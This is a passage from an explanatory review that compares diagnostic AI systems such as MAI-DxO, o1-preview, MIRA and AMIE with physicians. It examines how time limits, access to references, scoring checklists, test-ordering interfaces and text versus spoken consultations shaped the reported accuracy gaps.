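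The effect of time is harder to judge, because the doctors had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests. Each completed about 36 cases, or roughly seven hours of work, without learning whether any of their answers were right. These conditions gave them a reason to move on once they had a plausible diagnosis. Nobody tested how they would do with an hour and a single case.

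The system could also ask up to five questions or order up to three tests in a turn, while the doctors made their requests one at a time. When Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO one request at a time, its accuracy on the 56 cases was the same, so batching did not contribute to the system's accuracy. This result is less informative about the doctors, who had to type each request and read the reply before making the next. They made about 14 requests per case, or one every 51 seconds, and some may have asked less than they would have in person.

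The doctors' most obvious handicap was that Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. There was a good reason for this, since the journal's cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. Nori and colleagues also concede that doctors in practice are free to consult guidelines, textbooks and colleagues. King and Nori (2025) were less reserved in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, where they put the system's success rate at more than four times that of "a group of experienced physicians".

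### What looking things up was worth

The *Science* version includes doctors working with and without references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors got 22% of the journal's cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO got 83%. The claim changed to reflect the comparison with doctors who had references. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Compared with doctors without references, it would still have been nearly four times as accurate.

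The effect on the gap is simple to work out:

closed-book gap: 83 − 22 = 61 points

open-book gap: 83 − 36 = 47 points

share due to references: (61 − 47) / 61 = 23%

If the doctors and cases in the two conditions were comparable, the lack of references accounted for a little under a quarter of the AI's lead over closed-book doctors. Open-book doctors solved about 60% more cases than closed-book doctors, so the lack of references was a real handicap, but it was not the main reason for the AI's lead.

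The 14 points could overstate how much references help doctors, because doctors allowed to use them may find the published case itself. If references were otherwise useless and doctors who found the case always answered correctly, finding it in 18% of cases would raise the score from 22% to 36%, so they can't have found it more often than that. In that extreme example, the true value of references would be zero and the whole 61-point gap would remain.

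The 14 points could also be too low. Doctors need time to use references well, and these doctors may have searched in a hurry. In the study by van der Vegt and colleagues, participants who felt rushed gained much less from a search tool. But they were answering clinical questions that they could more or less type into the search box. A doctor with a puzzling case has to suspect a disease before looking it up, which probably limits how much even a long search can help.

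It is also debatable which of the two gaps is closer to equal conditions. The preprint describes no search tool for MAI-DxO, so both sides were formally closed-book in 2025. But a language model has absorbed far more medical literature in training than a doctor has. Anyone who counts that memory as part of the model's ability can defend the closed-book comparison. Since no clinic would ask a doctor to work without references, the open-book figure is more useful for nearly every practical purpose. Even the open-book gap of 47 points does not reflect fully equal conditions, because nobody varied the doctors' time or the typed interface.

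The doctors did better on the second set of cases, which consists of 325 emergency patients. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these records as closer in form to discharge summaries. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and the doctors 47%. This 33-point gap is still far larger than the 12 points by which an OpenAI model led physicians on emergency records in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). MAI-DxO did about as well as on the journal's cases, so the gap shrank mainly because the doctors scored higher. Part of their deficit on the journal's cases is therefore due to how unusual those cases are, since a generalist has little practice with them.

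### Is asking more questions a condition or a skill?

In most comparisons, readers can only guess at the role of patience. With SDBench, one form of patience can be measured by counting the questions each side asks. The doctors in the 2025 study averaged 6.6 questions per case.

MAI-DxO can ask many more questions, as a case printed in the preprint shows. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions in three rounds before ordering any tests, covering her medicines, past operations, dry eyes, travel, hobbies and family history. One question was whether she had already had any scans and what they had found. The gatekeeper replied with the results of two CT scans and an MRI, which described abnormal tissue around her kidneys and aorta. These results added nothing to the bill because MAI-DxO got them by asking a question.

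There is a good case for treating this persistence as a working condition. At the 2025 doctors' pace of 51 seconds per request, those 15 questions would take nearly 13 minutes, longer than they spent on an average case. The system doesn't have to spend that time. The pricing also favors the system, because 30 questions are billed at the same $300 as one, although doctors' time is among the scarcest resources in a clinic. The simulated patient also never forgets, gets tired or leaves. Doctors who have spent 12 years in short appointments will have learned to ask a few questions and then order tests, which is sensible when most patients have something ordinary. If that habit explains their scores, longer appointments and some practice might change it.

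But the doctors could have asked more, since they had no time limit and no cap on questions, and deciding when one knows enough is a large part of diagnosis. Asking more also helps only if the questions are good. DoNews describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Plain GPT-5 ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy. Both systems could keep asking questions indefinitely, so patience alone doesn't explain why MAI-DxO solved the case.

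The 2025 results for weaker models are also evidence against patience as the full explanation. GPT-4o, an older and less capable model than o3, got 49.3% right on the full set of cases, with a slightly smaller bill than the doctors. It beat even the best doctor on both accuracy and cost. It evidently did not win by spending more on tests, but it may have asked many more questions than the doctors, because the bill measures questions far less well than tests.

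Both explanations probably hold to some extent, but the published scores don't show how much each contributes. To find out, researchers could give doctors the system's questions along with the answers and ask for a diagnosis. If the doctors then came close to 80%, their main problem would have been stopping too soon or asking the wrong questions. If they stayed near 36%, they would mostly lack the knowledge to recognize the disease. Researchers could also limit MAI-DxO to six questions to see how much its score depends on asking more.

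### What each level of accuracy cost

Whether MAI-DxO is cheaper than doctors depends on the setting, though Microsoft presents it as both cheaper and more accurate. The table gives the average estimated cost per journal case, with the 2026 costs as DoNews lists them.

| Version | Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Doctors, closed-book | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
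| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Doctors, open-book | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO without a budget | 83.2% | $5,430 |

In the budgeted setting, the system receives the estimated price of its tests and can cancel some. It then costs less than half as much as the open-book doctors and loses about two points of accuracy. At its 83.2% setting, it costs 15% more than they do. The last few points of accuracy are expensive in both versions and would not be worth thousands of dollars for most patients.

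The open-book doctors of 2026 also spent about 60% more per case than the closed-book doctors of 2025, though the comparison is rough because the two versions may differ in other ways. If reading about a disease prompts a doctor to order the test for it, then references improve accuracy partly through extra testing, and some of the 14 points came from higher spending. This is consistent with the preprint, in which the doctors who spent more in 2025 tended to be more accurate.

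These are list prices in a simulation. They leave out travel, the time a specialist spends reading a scan, and any non-financial burden of a test. In SDBench, biopsy results arrive immediately and biopsies never cause bleeding. Nori and colleagues call the estimates first-order approximations, useful for comparing participants who all face the same prices.

### Individual doctors, specialists and teams

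The doctors in these comparisons were generalists working alone. In a hospital, a generalist would usually refer these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues give the example of a hard-to-identify cancer, where the primary care doctor forms a first idea and sends the patient to an oncologist, who runs the advanced tests. On SDBench, the generalists had to complete the diagnosis themselves. Nori and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of such cases.

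The researchers also ask whether AI should be measured against individual doctors or whole hospital teams, and leave the question open. The answer depends on what the AI would replace. In a remote clinic with one doctor and no access to specialists, a generalist is the right comparison, and the 47-point gap is a fair first estimate of what the system might add on very hard cases. In a large teaching hospital, a generalist would refer such cases to specialists, so the gap is little evidence of whether the system would improve on current care. The study tested no specialists or teams, so nobody knows how they would score on SDBench.

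The choice of doctor can matter as much as access to references. In 2025 the best participant, working from memory, scored 41%, higher than the 2026 average with references. Some of that is luck, because if all 21 doctors had been equally good and had each done 36 cases, the best would still have scored about 33% by chance. But 41% is high enough to suggest real differences in ability, even among generalists.

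At Heidelberg University Hospital, Jakob Kather and colleagues tested another system, MIRA, on more than 500 emergency cases. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that MIRA averaged 87.8%, against 78.1% for a group of six doctors from different specialties. The lead of about 10 points is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 33 on its emergency cases. The use of specialists may well explain some of the difference, but the cases and the systems also differed. The article doesn't make clear whether the six doctors conferred, and if they worked separately, MIRA was still being compared with individuals rather than a team.

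### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

Every patient in the journal's cases had a real disease, usually a serious one, and none had a harmless complaint. A participant therefore loses nothing by always suspecting something rare, but a doctor who did this in a clinic would send many well people for scans and biopsies. Nori and colleagues say that for this reason they could not measure false positives, and that they don't know whether the system's lead extends to everyday conditions. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but those patients were also ill enough for a hospital to admit them.

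This gap in the test also makes the doctors' scores harder to interpret. Their training and experience push them towards common explanations, which are usually right in practice but were usually wrong in these cases. A mixed set of cases, with many minor illnesses and a few rare ones, would reward that tendency and might narrow the AI's lead. The lead might also remain if the system were equally good at recognizing when nothing much is wrong.

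Nori and colleagues state in the preprint that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of MAI-DxO in real-world use. They describe both the doctors' scores and the costs as first-order approximations. Microsoft next plans to test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and the researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Many people in a waiting room have nothing serious, so the study could provide the first figures on how often the system raises a false alarm.

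## OpenAI's o1-preview and physicians on emergency records and reasoning tests

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial whose cases, scoring methods and physicians' scores later researchers have reused. Fifty US physicians had one hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half had only the references. GPT-4 also answered the cases alone.

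The median score was 74% for physicians with references, 76% for physicians who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The 2-point difference between the two groups of physicians may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that this interval excludes a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians with references, with an interval from 2 to 30.

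### One hour for six cases

For each case, participants filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points. An empty box earned nothing, so a physician who knew that a normal scan argued against the second diagnosis but didn't write it down lost the same points as one who didn't know.

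Participants had an hour for six cases, or ten minutes per case. Physicians without GPT-4 spent a median of 565 seconds per case, and the typical participant finished five cases. They had to read each case, look up anything they were unsure of and type about a dozen entries. The hour doesn't really limit GPT-4, which can fill in a grid in about a minute.

The time limit may still have had little effect on the physicians' scores. Goh and colleagues told them to put quality before finishing, and the main analysis counted only completed cases, so a physician could spend 20 minutes on each one without losing points. Few did, and three quarters of the cases completed without GPT-4 took about 13 minutes or less. Perhaps the physicians had nothing to add, or perhaps they hurried because they had more cases to do. A third group with an hour for a single case would have helped show which explanation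 was right.

Apart from time, the conditions were closer to equal than in most such studies. GPT-4 and the physicians read the same text, the physicians had references, and the graders scored both sets of answers together without knowing which were GPT-4's.

### Physicians' scores from earlier studies

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, o1-preview. OpenAI released it in September 2024, and it reasons through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers write that the model outperformed physicians in all six experiments, with "hundreds of physicians" as the baseline. Only two physicians worked on cases for this study, in the experiment with emergency records. For the other five experiments, the researchers gave o1-preview cases from earlier studies and compared its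 scores with those that physicians had received there.

| Experiment | Source of the physicians' scores | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing diagnoses for 143 hard published cases | Earlier study of 101 of the cases | Lower than the model on those 101 | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78.3% |
| Written reasoning in 20 teaching cases | Earlier study | Perfect score on 28 of 80 answers | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers |
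| Managing five cases | Earlier trial | 34% | 89% |
| Diagnostic reasoning in six cases | Goh and colleagues | 74% | 97% |
| Estimating the probability of disease in five cases | Earlier survey of 553 clinicians | Larger errors on most estimates | Smaller errors on most estimates |
| Listing diagnoses for 76 emergency patients at triage | The study itself | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% |

The model's lead is less certain in some of these experiments. In the teaching cases, graders used a ten-point scale to score how well each answer documented clinical reasoning. They also measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in the answer at the first stage of each case. The median share for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the results for attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors), residents (doctors still training in a specialty) or GPT-4.

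On the six cases from Goh and colleagues, o1-preview scored an estimated 20 points higher than physicians with references, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the difference was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4's smaller lead on the same cases was significant, probably in part because GPT-4 answered each case three times and o1-preview answered each only once.

The probability experiment compared clinicians' and o1-preview's estimates of the chance that a patient had a disease, before and after a test. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) list 12 of these estimates in the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. For one patient with a positive heart test, the correct answer was between 2% and 11%. The median clinician estimated 70% and o1-preview about 11%. Both were far too high on a urinary infection whose true probability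 was at most 8.3% after a positive test. The median clinician estimated 80% and o1-preview 90%. The model's average error was smaller than the clinicians' on 11 of the 12 estimates.

A baseline reused from an earlier study reflects that study's conditions. The physicians who scored 74% had one hour for up to six cases, while o1-preview, which scored 97%, had no such limit. The grading also differed. In the original trial, graders scored human and GPT-4 answers together and blind. For o1-preview, two physicians scored only the model's new answers, and the preprint describes blinding only for the emergency records. A generous grader would therefore raise only the model's score.

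*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a critical letter published online by *Science*, makes a similar complaint about graders. It also states incorrectly that the earlier physicians worked on different cases. They answered the same cases as o1-preview, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gaps. Lenient grading might account for a few points, but hardly for the 55-point gap between 34% and 89%. Researchers could check by mixing some of the old physician answers with the new model answers and having the same people grade them all blind.

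### The emergency records

For the sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly sampled patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had admitted from its emergency department to a general ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76 of them. Two attending physicians and o1, the finished version of o1-preview, read the same text from each patient's record at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. At triage, when a nurse decides how quickly a patient needs a doctor, the text contained little more than the main complaint, vital signs and nurse's notes.

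Two other physicians had already read the full records and determined each patient's final diagnosis. They then scored each list from 0 to 5, where a 4 or 5 means the list contains the final diagnosis or something very close to it. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
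| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 led the better physician by nine of the 76 patients at triage, eight after the evaluation and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

The scorers could seldom tell who had written a list. Before scoring, the researchers used software to reduce each answer to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses and spell out abbreviations. One scorer answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and identified the source correctly for 15.2%. The other couldn't tell for 94.4% and was right for 3.1%. The first scorer was therefore right in about nine of ten guesses, so some lists were recognizable, but only about one in six. The blinding was much stronger than in the comparisons of patient messages.

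Time is harder to assess. The preprint sets no time limit for the two physicians and describes them as using only the information in the record. Each physician wrote three lists for each of 76 patients, or 228 in total, which is repetitive work. Comparing their early lists with their later ones would show whether tedium lowered their scores.

### Internists in place of emergency doctors

Both comparison physicians were internists, who treat adults on hospital wards and in clinics, although some news reports presented the result as a win over emergency doctors. Panthagani (2026), who is training in emergency medicine, objects in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that emergency doctors have far more practice at listing diagnoses from very little information. Panthagani also points out that the internists trailed at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle and did better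 at admission, which internists normally handle. NPR corrected its story after the criticism.

The gap may also have narrowed because the text at admission included the admitting team's own assessment and plan. By then the treating doctors had written down much of the answer, and anyone who read their notes carefully could repeat it. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning* treats the narrowing as a sign that AI's advantage fades as information accumulates, but the notes could also have caused it. Triage is therefore the best test of independent judgement among the three stages, though even there the nurse had entered a presumptive diagnosis.

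Two people are also too few to represent any specialty. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the two internists were 9 points apart, almost as far as the better one was behind o1. A third internist might have matched the model or scored well below the other two. An experienced emergency doctor might have done better than either internist, but the scoring could have penalized the habits of that specialty.

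### Whether triage calls for the final diagnosis

Panthagani writes that an emergency doctor's first aim is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. An emergency doctor listing five possible diagnoses for a patient with chest pain would therefore lean towards dangerous conditions such as a heart attack, even if heartburn is more likely. That is sensible practice, but the list loses points if the final diagnosis is heartburn. If o1 had been compared with emergency doctors, its lead could have grown because they were being careful. The effect would probably have been limited in this sample, because the hospital admitted all 76 patients and few of them can have had anything as harmless as heartburn.

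Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and write that emergency decisions often center on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, similarly distinguished a blinded second opinion from real-time decisions.

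A second opinion that names the right disease from a triage note could still help the next doctor who sees the patient. Researchers would need to count how often o1-preview and the physicians each leave out a deadly condition to find out which would be safer at triage. The closest figure in the study is the count of diagnoses not to be missed in the teaching cases, where o1-preview had no clear lead. There were only 18 of these cases, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

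### How longer lists earn higher scores

The largest gap in the *Science* paper is on the five management cases, where o1-preview scored 89% and physicians without GPT-4 scored 34%. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The physicians' scores come from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 92 physicians. A panel of experts had agreed on the scoring.

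*Enumeration Versus Reasoning* describes the scoring guide for one question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying. The guide lists 22 items worth 19 points in total, and respondents lose no points for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford enough food. A respondent who lists everything will do well on such a question without knowing what matters most. The letter describes one exception, a question about antibiotics that gives no points for clinically wrong choices.

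An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a checklist contains 20 useful tests, each worth one point. A physician names 8 tests, 7 of which are on the checklist. A model names the same 8 and 22 more, 9 of which are on the checklist.

| | Physician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests named | 8 | 30 |
| Tests on the checklist | 7 | 16 |
| Tests not on the checklist | 1 | 14 |
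| Score with no deductions | 35% | 80% |
| Score if each unlisted test costs a point | 30% | 10% |

The first eight tests are identical, so the model's 45-point lead comes entirely from continuing the list. Deducting one point per unlisted test reverses the result. The right deduction depends on how much harm an unnecessary test does, which is small for another blood test and considerable for a bone marrow biopsy.

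Lists of diagnoses have the same property. If p₁ is the chance that the first diagnosis is right, p₂ the chance for the second and so on, a list of k different diagnoses contains the right one with probability

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

and each added diagnosis can only raise that total. In the experiment with hard published cases, the prompt set no limit on the length of the list. On the 101 cases that physicians had also attempted, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right in 66.3%, while its first ten included the right one in 81.2%.

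But list length can't explain all of the model's results. On those 101 cases, o1-preview also beat the physicians when only the first diagnosis counted. In the emergency experiment, nobody could list more than five diagnoses, although a physician who stopped at three had fewer chances to be right than a model that listed five. List length also can't affect the probability estimates, because each one is a single number.

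Even for the management cases, the effect of length is an inference, because nobody has scored the answers again with a length limit. GPT-4 also tends to write at length but scored only 42%, so o1-preview either listed much more than GPT-4 or chose better. Thoroughness also deserves some credit, since the experts who wrote the checklist thought each item worth including. A physician who leaves out the question about food may have forgotten it, thought it minor or wanted to finish. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking everyone for their ten most important steps, then asking the physicians to add anything else they would consider.

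### MIRA and its two groups of physicians

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) recruited physicians for their own study instead of using a baseline from another study. They built MIRA, a system based on GPT-4o and o1-preview that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient by chat, orders tests, prescribes drugs and ends the case by admitting the patient with a diagnosis. The cases come from the records of real emergency patients in Boston, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia.

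MIRA got the diagnosis right in 88.9% of 574 cases. The 87.8% and 78.1% mentioned earlier come from the 311 cases that physicians also worked through. Four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%. The Chinese newspaper article mistakenly attributed that figure to the group of six, which included four residents and scored 71.1%. Within each group, every case went to a single physician, so nobody conferred. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that MIRA's underlying models are already outdated, so a version with current models would probably score higher.

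The first version of the paper had only the group of six physicians. In their reports, which *Nature* released in a *Peer Review File*, the referees objected that most of the six were residents and that none was a specialist in emergency medicine. The published paper adds the board-certified group. MIRA's lead over these more experienced physicians is 9.7 points instead of 16.7, or about 40% smaller.

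Neither group contained emergency specialists, because Germany has no separate specialty for emergency medicine. Junior doctors usually staff its emergency departments, with board-certified colleagues on call. The mixed group is therefore more like the doctors MIRA would work beside in a German hospital, while the board-certified group is a better standard for judgement.

Ferber and colleagues describe the physicians' conditions as identical to MIRA's. The physicians chatted with the same simulated patient and had the same tools, on a screen that imitated commercial hospital software. The paper gives no time limit for them, and they could ask as many questions as they liked, whereas MIRA had to finish after about 20 turns. Of the eight conditions, only pancreatic cancer came with a summary of the patient's earlier tests and treatment, which both sides could open. MIRA had no way to search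 the medical literature, and the paper doesn't mention reference materials for the physicians.

The same tools can suit one side better. The system offered no standard panels of blood tests, so participants had to choose each value separately from 246 options. A model can write out 30 names in seconds, but a physician has to find and tick 30 boxes, and each board-certified physician had about 78 cases. The physicians requested 28.3% of the blood values in the original records, while MIRA requested 51.1%. For imaging, which takes only a few choices, the physicians requested slightly more of the original tests than MIRA. One referee called the exercise "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Adding the usual panels would show how many of the blood tests the physicians left out were due to the interface.

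MIRA's longer lists of tests raise the same question about scoring as the management cases. Ferber and colleagues addressed it with a measure called the Tversky distance, which counts an unnecessary test twice as heavily as a missed one:

distance = 1 − hits / (hits + 2 × extra tests + missed tests)

A lower distance means a closer match to the tests in the original record. In the invented example above, the physician has 7 hits, 1 extra test and 13 missed ones, for a distance of 0.68. The model has 16 hits, 14 extra tests and 4 missed ones, for a distance of 0.67, so its 45-point lead almost disappears. MIRA, however, kept its lead on this measure, with 0.61 against 0.78 for the board-certified physicians on blood tests and 0.51 against 0.63 on imaging. Its advantage in choosing tests therefore did not come only from listing many, although the tick boxes may have widened the difference for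 blood tests.

The widest gap in the study was in recording the medicines that patients had been taking at home. MIRA recorded 95.2% of them, and the board-certified physicians recorded 12.5%. A referee objected that the first version of the paper gave physicians no credit for writing "continue home medications", which is normal shorthand. The 12.5% already counts such notes as complete.

In the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Kather attributes the gap mainly to how emergency doctors divide their time, not to a lack of skill. The supplement cites a study in which a full medication history took a median of 24 minutes, and doctors in busy departments often leave that job to nurses or pharmacists. But the simulation had no other patients waiting and no pharmacist to finish the list. The physicians may have followed their usual routine anyway, or found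 it tedious to enter the drugs one by one. Explicitly telling them to record every medicine would show how much of the gap came from how they understood the task.

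## Google's AMIE and primary care doctors in text consultations

In the studies so far, the doctors answered a message, read a record or questioned a simulated patient. A consultation with a live person adds another working condition, the medium of communication. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google language model trained for medical conversations. Both interviewed the same patients by typing in a chat window. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors and scored higher on nearly every rating of its manner. But doctors learn to interview patients aloud and usually in person, so typing may have held them back.

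### How the consultations worked

The study involved 20 primary care doctors, half in Canada and half in India, and 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients. Each scenario ran twice with the same actor, once with a doctor and once with AMIE, in random order. The actors did not know which they were talking to and had instructions to end the chat within 20 minutes. The doctor or AMIE then listed three to ten possible diagnoses and wrote a plan.

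Three specialists scored each pair of consultations on 32 scales and rated AMIE significantly higher on 30. The actors used 26 scales and rated AMIE significantly higher on 25. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors invented facts or in how well they judged whether the patient needed a video or in-person visit.

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of scenarios and the doctors' in 66%, according to the figures in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 90% of scenarios and among the doctors' first three in 76%. AMIE listed more diagnoses than the doctors, who averaged about five, but longer lists can't explain either gap because both had to give at least three.

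### Typing as a working condition

Doctors write to patients mostly about prescriptions and test results. Interviewing them by live chat requires a different approach. AMIE's training data included transcripts of nearly 99,000 in-person visits, which averaged 150 turns, while the simulated chats that Google generated to train it averaged 21. With fewer turns, a doctor who is used to asking one short question at a time has to combine several in each message.

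AMIE had far more practice at text consultations than the doctors did. Each round of its training used 11,686 simulated chats, and a critic (another copy of the model) suggested improvements. The doctors had two practice sessions. Tu and colleagues accept that the doctors might have done better with proper training, and write that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice".

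Typing also limits how much a doctor can say in a fixed session. Suppose a doctor spends five of the 20 minutes typing, at 40 words a minute, and the rest reading, thinking and waiting for answers. The doctor would write 200 words. Speaking at 150 words a minute, the doctor would get through 750 in the same five minutes, and AMIE can write that many in seconds.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the study's preprint, includes two chats with the same patient, a 45-year-old woman whose chest pain had stopped. AMIE wrote about 450 words in six messages, and the doctor wrote about 200 in nine. Both learned that she smoked, that her father had had a heart attack and that the pain had affected her left arm. Both correctly put a heart problem first on their lists of possible diagnoses. Almost half of AMIE's words were in one message that explained angina and heartburn and described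 the tests she could expect. The doctor explained very little. Someone scoring the explanations would reasonably prefer AMIE's, but the doctor might have explained much more in a spoken consultation.

Across the whole study, too, AMIE wrote far more than the doctors did, although the chats had about the same number of turns and the actors wrote about as many words to the doctors as to AMIE. Tu and colleagues suggest that AMIE's longer, more structured replies may have seemed to take more time, which could partly explain its higher empathy ratings. The same problem affected the ratings of ChatGPT's written answers.

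### Gathering information and interpreting it

The doctors may have missed diagnoses because typing kept them from asking enough questions. To check, Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats and asked it to diagnose each case. Another language model graded its diagnoses.

| Who interviewed the patient | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | AMIE | Higher |
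| Doctor | AMIE | About the same as above |
| Doctor | Doctor | Lower |
| AMIE | Doctor | Not tested |

AMIE diagnosed patients about as accurately from the doctors' interviews as from its own, and in both cases significantly more accurately than the doctors did. The doctors had evidently collected enough information for AMIE to reach a good diagnosis. The researchers also cut the transcripts short at different points and found that AMIE's accuracy leveled off within the first ten turns, so more time for questions probably would not have helped it much.

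This is good evidence that AMIE's lead in diagnosis came from interpreting the information better. It only partly separates judgement from conditions, because it equalizes the information but not the other conditions. The doctors had to think about the case while typing and reading, and the awkward medium may have left them less attention for it. AMIE worked through three steps of reasoning before each reply. Doctors might interpret the information better if they read a finished transcript instead of conducting the interview, and testing them on AMIE's transcripts would fill the empty row of the table.

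The analysis also can't show what either side would have learned from a spoken interview. It covers only diagnosis, while most of the rating scales concerned communication, where typing speed and message length matter more.

### Adding pictures and guidelines

Google's next two studies still used text chat but changed what each side could use. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patients could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. This removed one disadvantage of text, since a patient no longer had to describe a rash in words. The study compared AMIE with 19 doctors on 105 scenarios. AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its first three in 80% of scenarios, and the doctors did so in 68%. AMIE's 12-point lead was close to its 14-point lead in the original study, although the model and the cases had also changed.

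The other study tested treatment over several visits, with 21 doctors and 100 scenarios. AMIE had a separate component that checked its plans against hundreds of pages of medical guidance. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that AMIE's plans for the first visit scored 95% for overall appropriateness, compared with 72% for the doctors' plans. Google makes a more modest claim, that AMIE matched the doctors in overall reasoning about treatment and did better in precision and in following guidelines. Even a doctor with the same guidelines couldn't read hundreds of pages during a chat, so some of AMIE's lead in following them may come from reading speed.

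### Letting the doctors speak

Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the medium directly in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. In a pilot study, doctors and a newer version of AMIE each handled 20 scenarios by text, by audio and by video. Unlike most comparisons, the pilot measured both the doctors and AMIE under the unfamiliar and the more familiar conditions. A language model scored the transcripts and written conclusions against a checklist for each case. The table shows AMIE's lead in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

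| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 20.8 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Observation and examination | 16.3 | 14.2 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 17.5 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Treatment plan | 7.5 | −2.4 | −5.0 |
| Communication | 22.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Overall | 16.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |

The doctors' overall score rose from 55.6% by text to 66.7% by audio and 68.9% by video. AMIE's rose from 72.4% by text to 73.7% by audio and 79.7% by video. AMIE's lead was 58% smaller by audio than by text, and 36% smaller by video.

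History-taking scores changed most between text and video. The doctors scored 57.5% when they typed and 77.5% when they spoke, while AMIE scored 78.3% both times. In reasoning and diagnosis, the doctors did about as well by text (75.0%) as by video (76.2%), and AMIE's lead did not shrink. This fits the earlier transcript analysis. Typing seems to make doctors less thorough, but they still learn enough to make a diagnosis, and AMIE's lead in diagnosis has some other cause.

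These are rough estimates. With only 20 consultations for each combination, the overall gap could easily have narrowed by chance. The scoring model was from the Gemini family, which this version of AMIE is also built on. The scoring model worked from transcripts, so a warm tone of voice could not raise the doctors' communication scores.

AMIE also has to reply faster in speech than in a text chat. A patient may not notice a 20-second wait for a written reply, but on a call the silence is awkward. In simulations, an earlier Google design took an average of 21.4 seconds to reply. The video version of AMIE reduced this to 2.6 seconds by giving quick spoken answers while other parts of the system reasoned in the background.

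In the main study, ten doctors and AMIE handled 100 new scenarios by video, and 20 other primary care doctors scored the results. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. That 14-point lead is close to the 12-point lead in the original text study. The model and the cases had changed, so comparing the two leads doesn't isolate the effect of speech, but AMIE clearly kept a lead when the doctors could talk. Consultations lasted about nine minutes on both sides, so extra time doesn't explain AMIE's lead.

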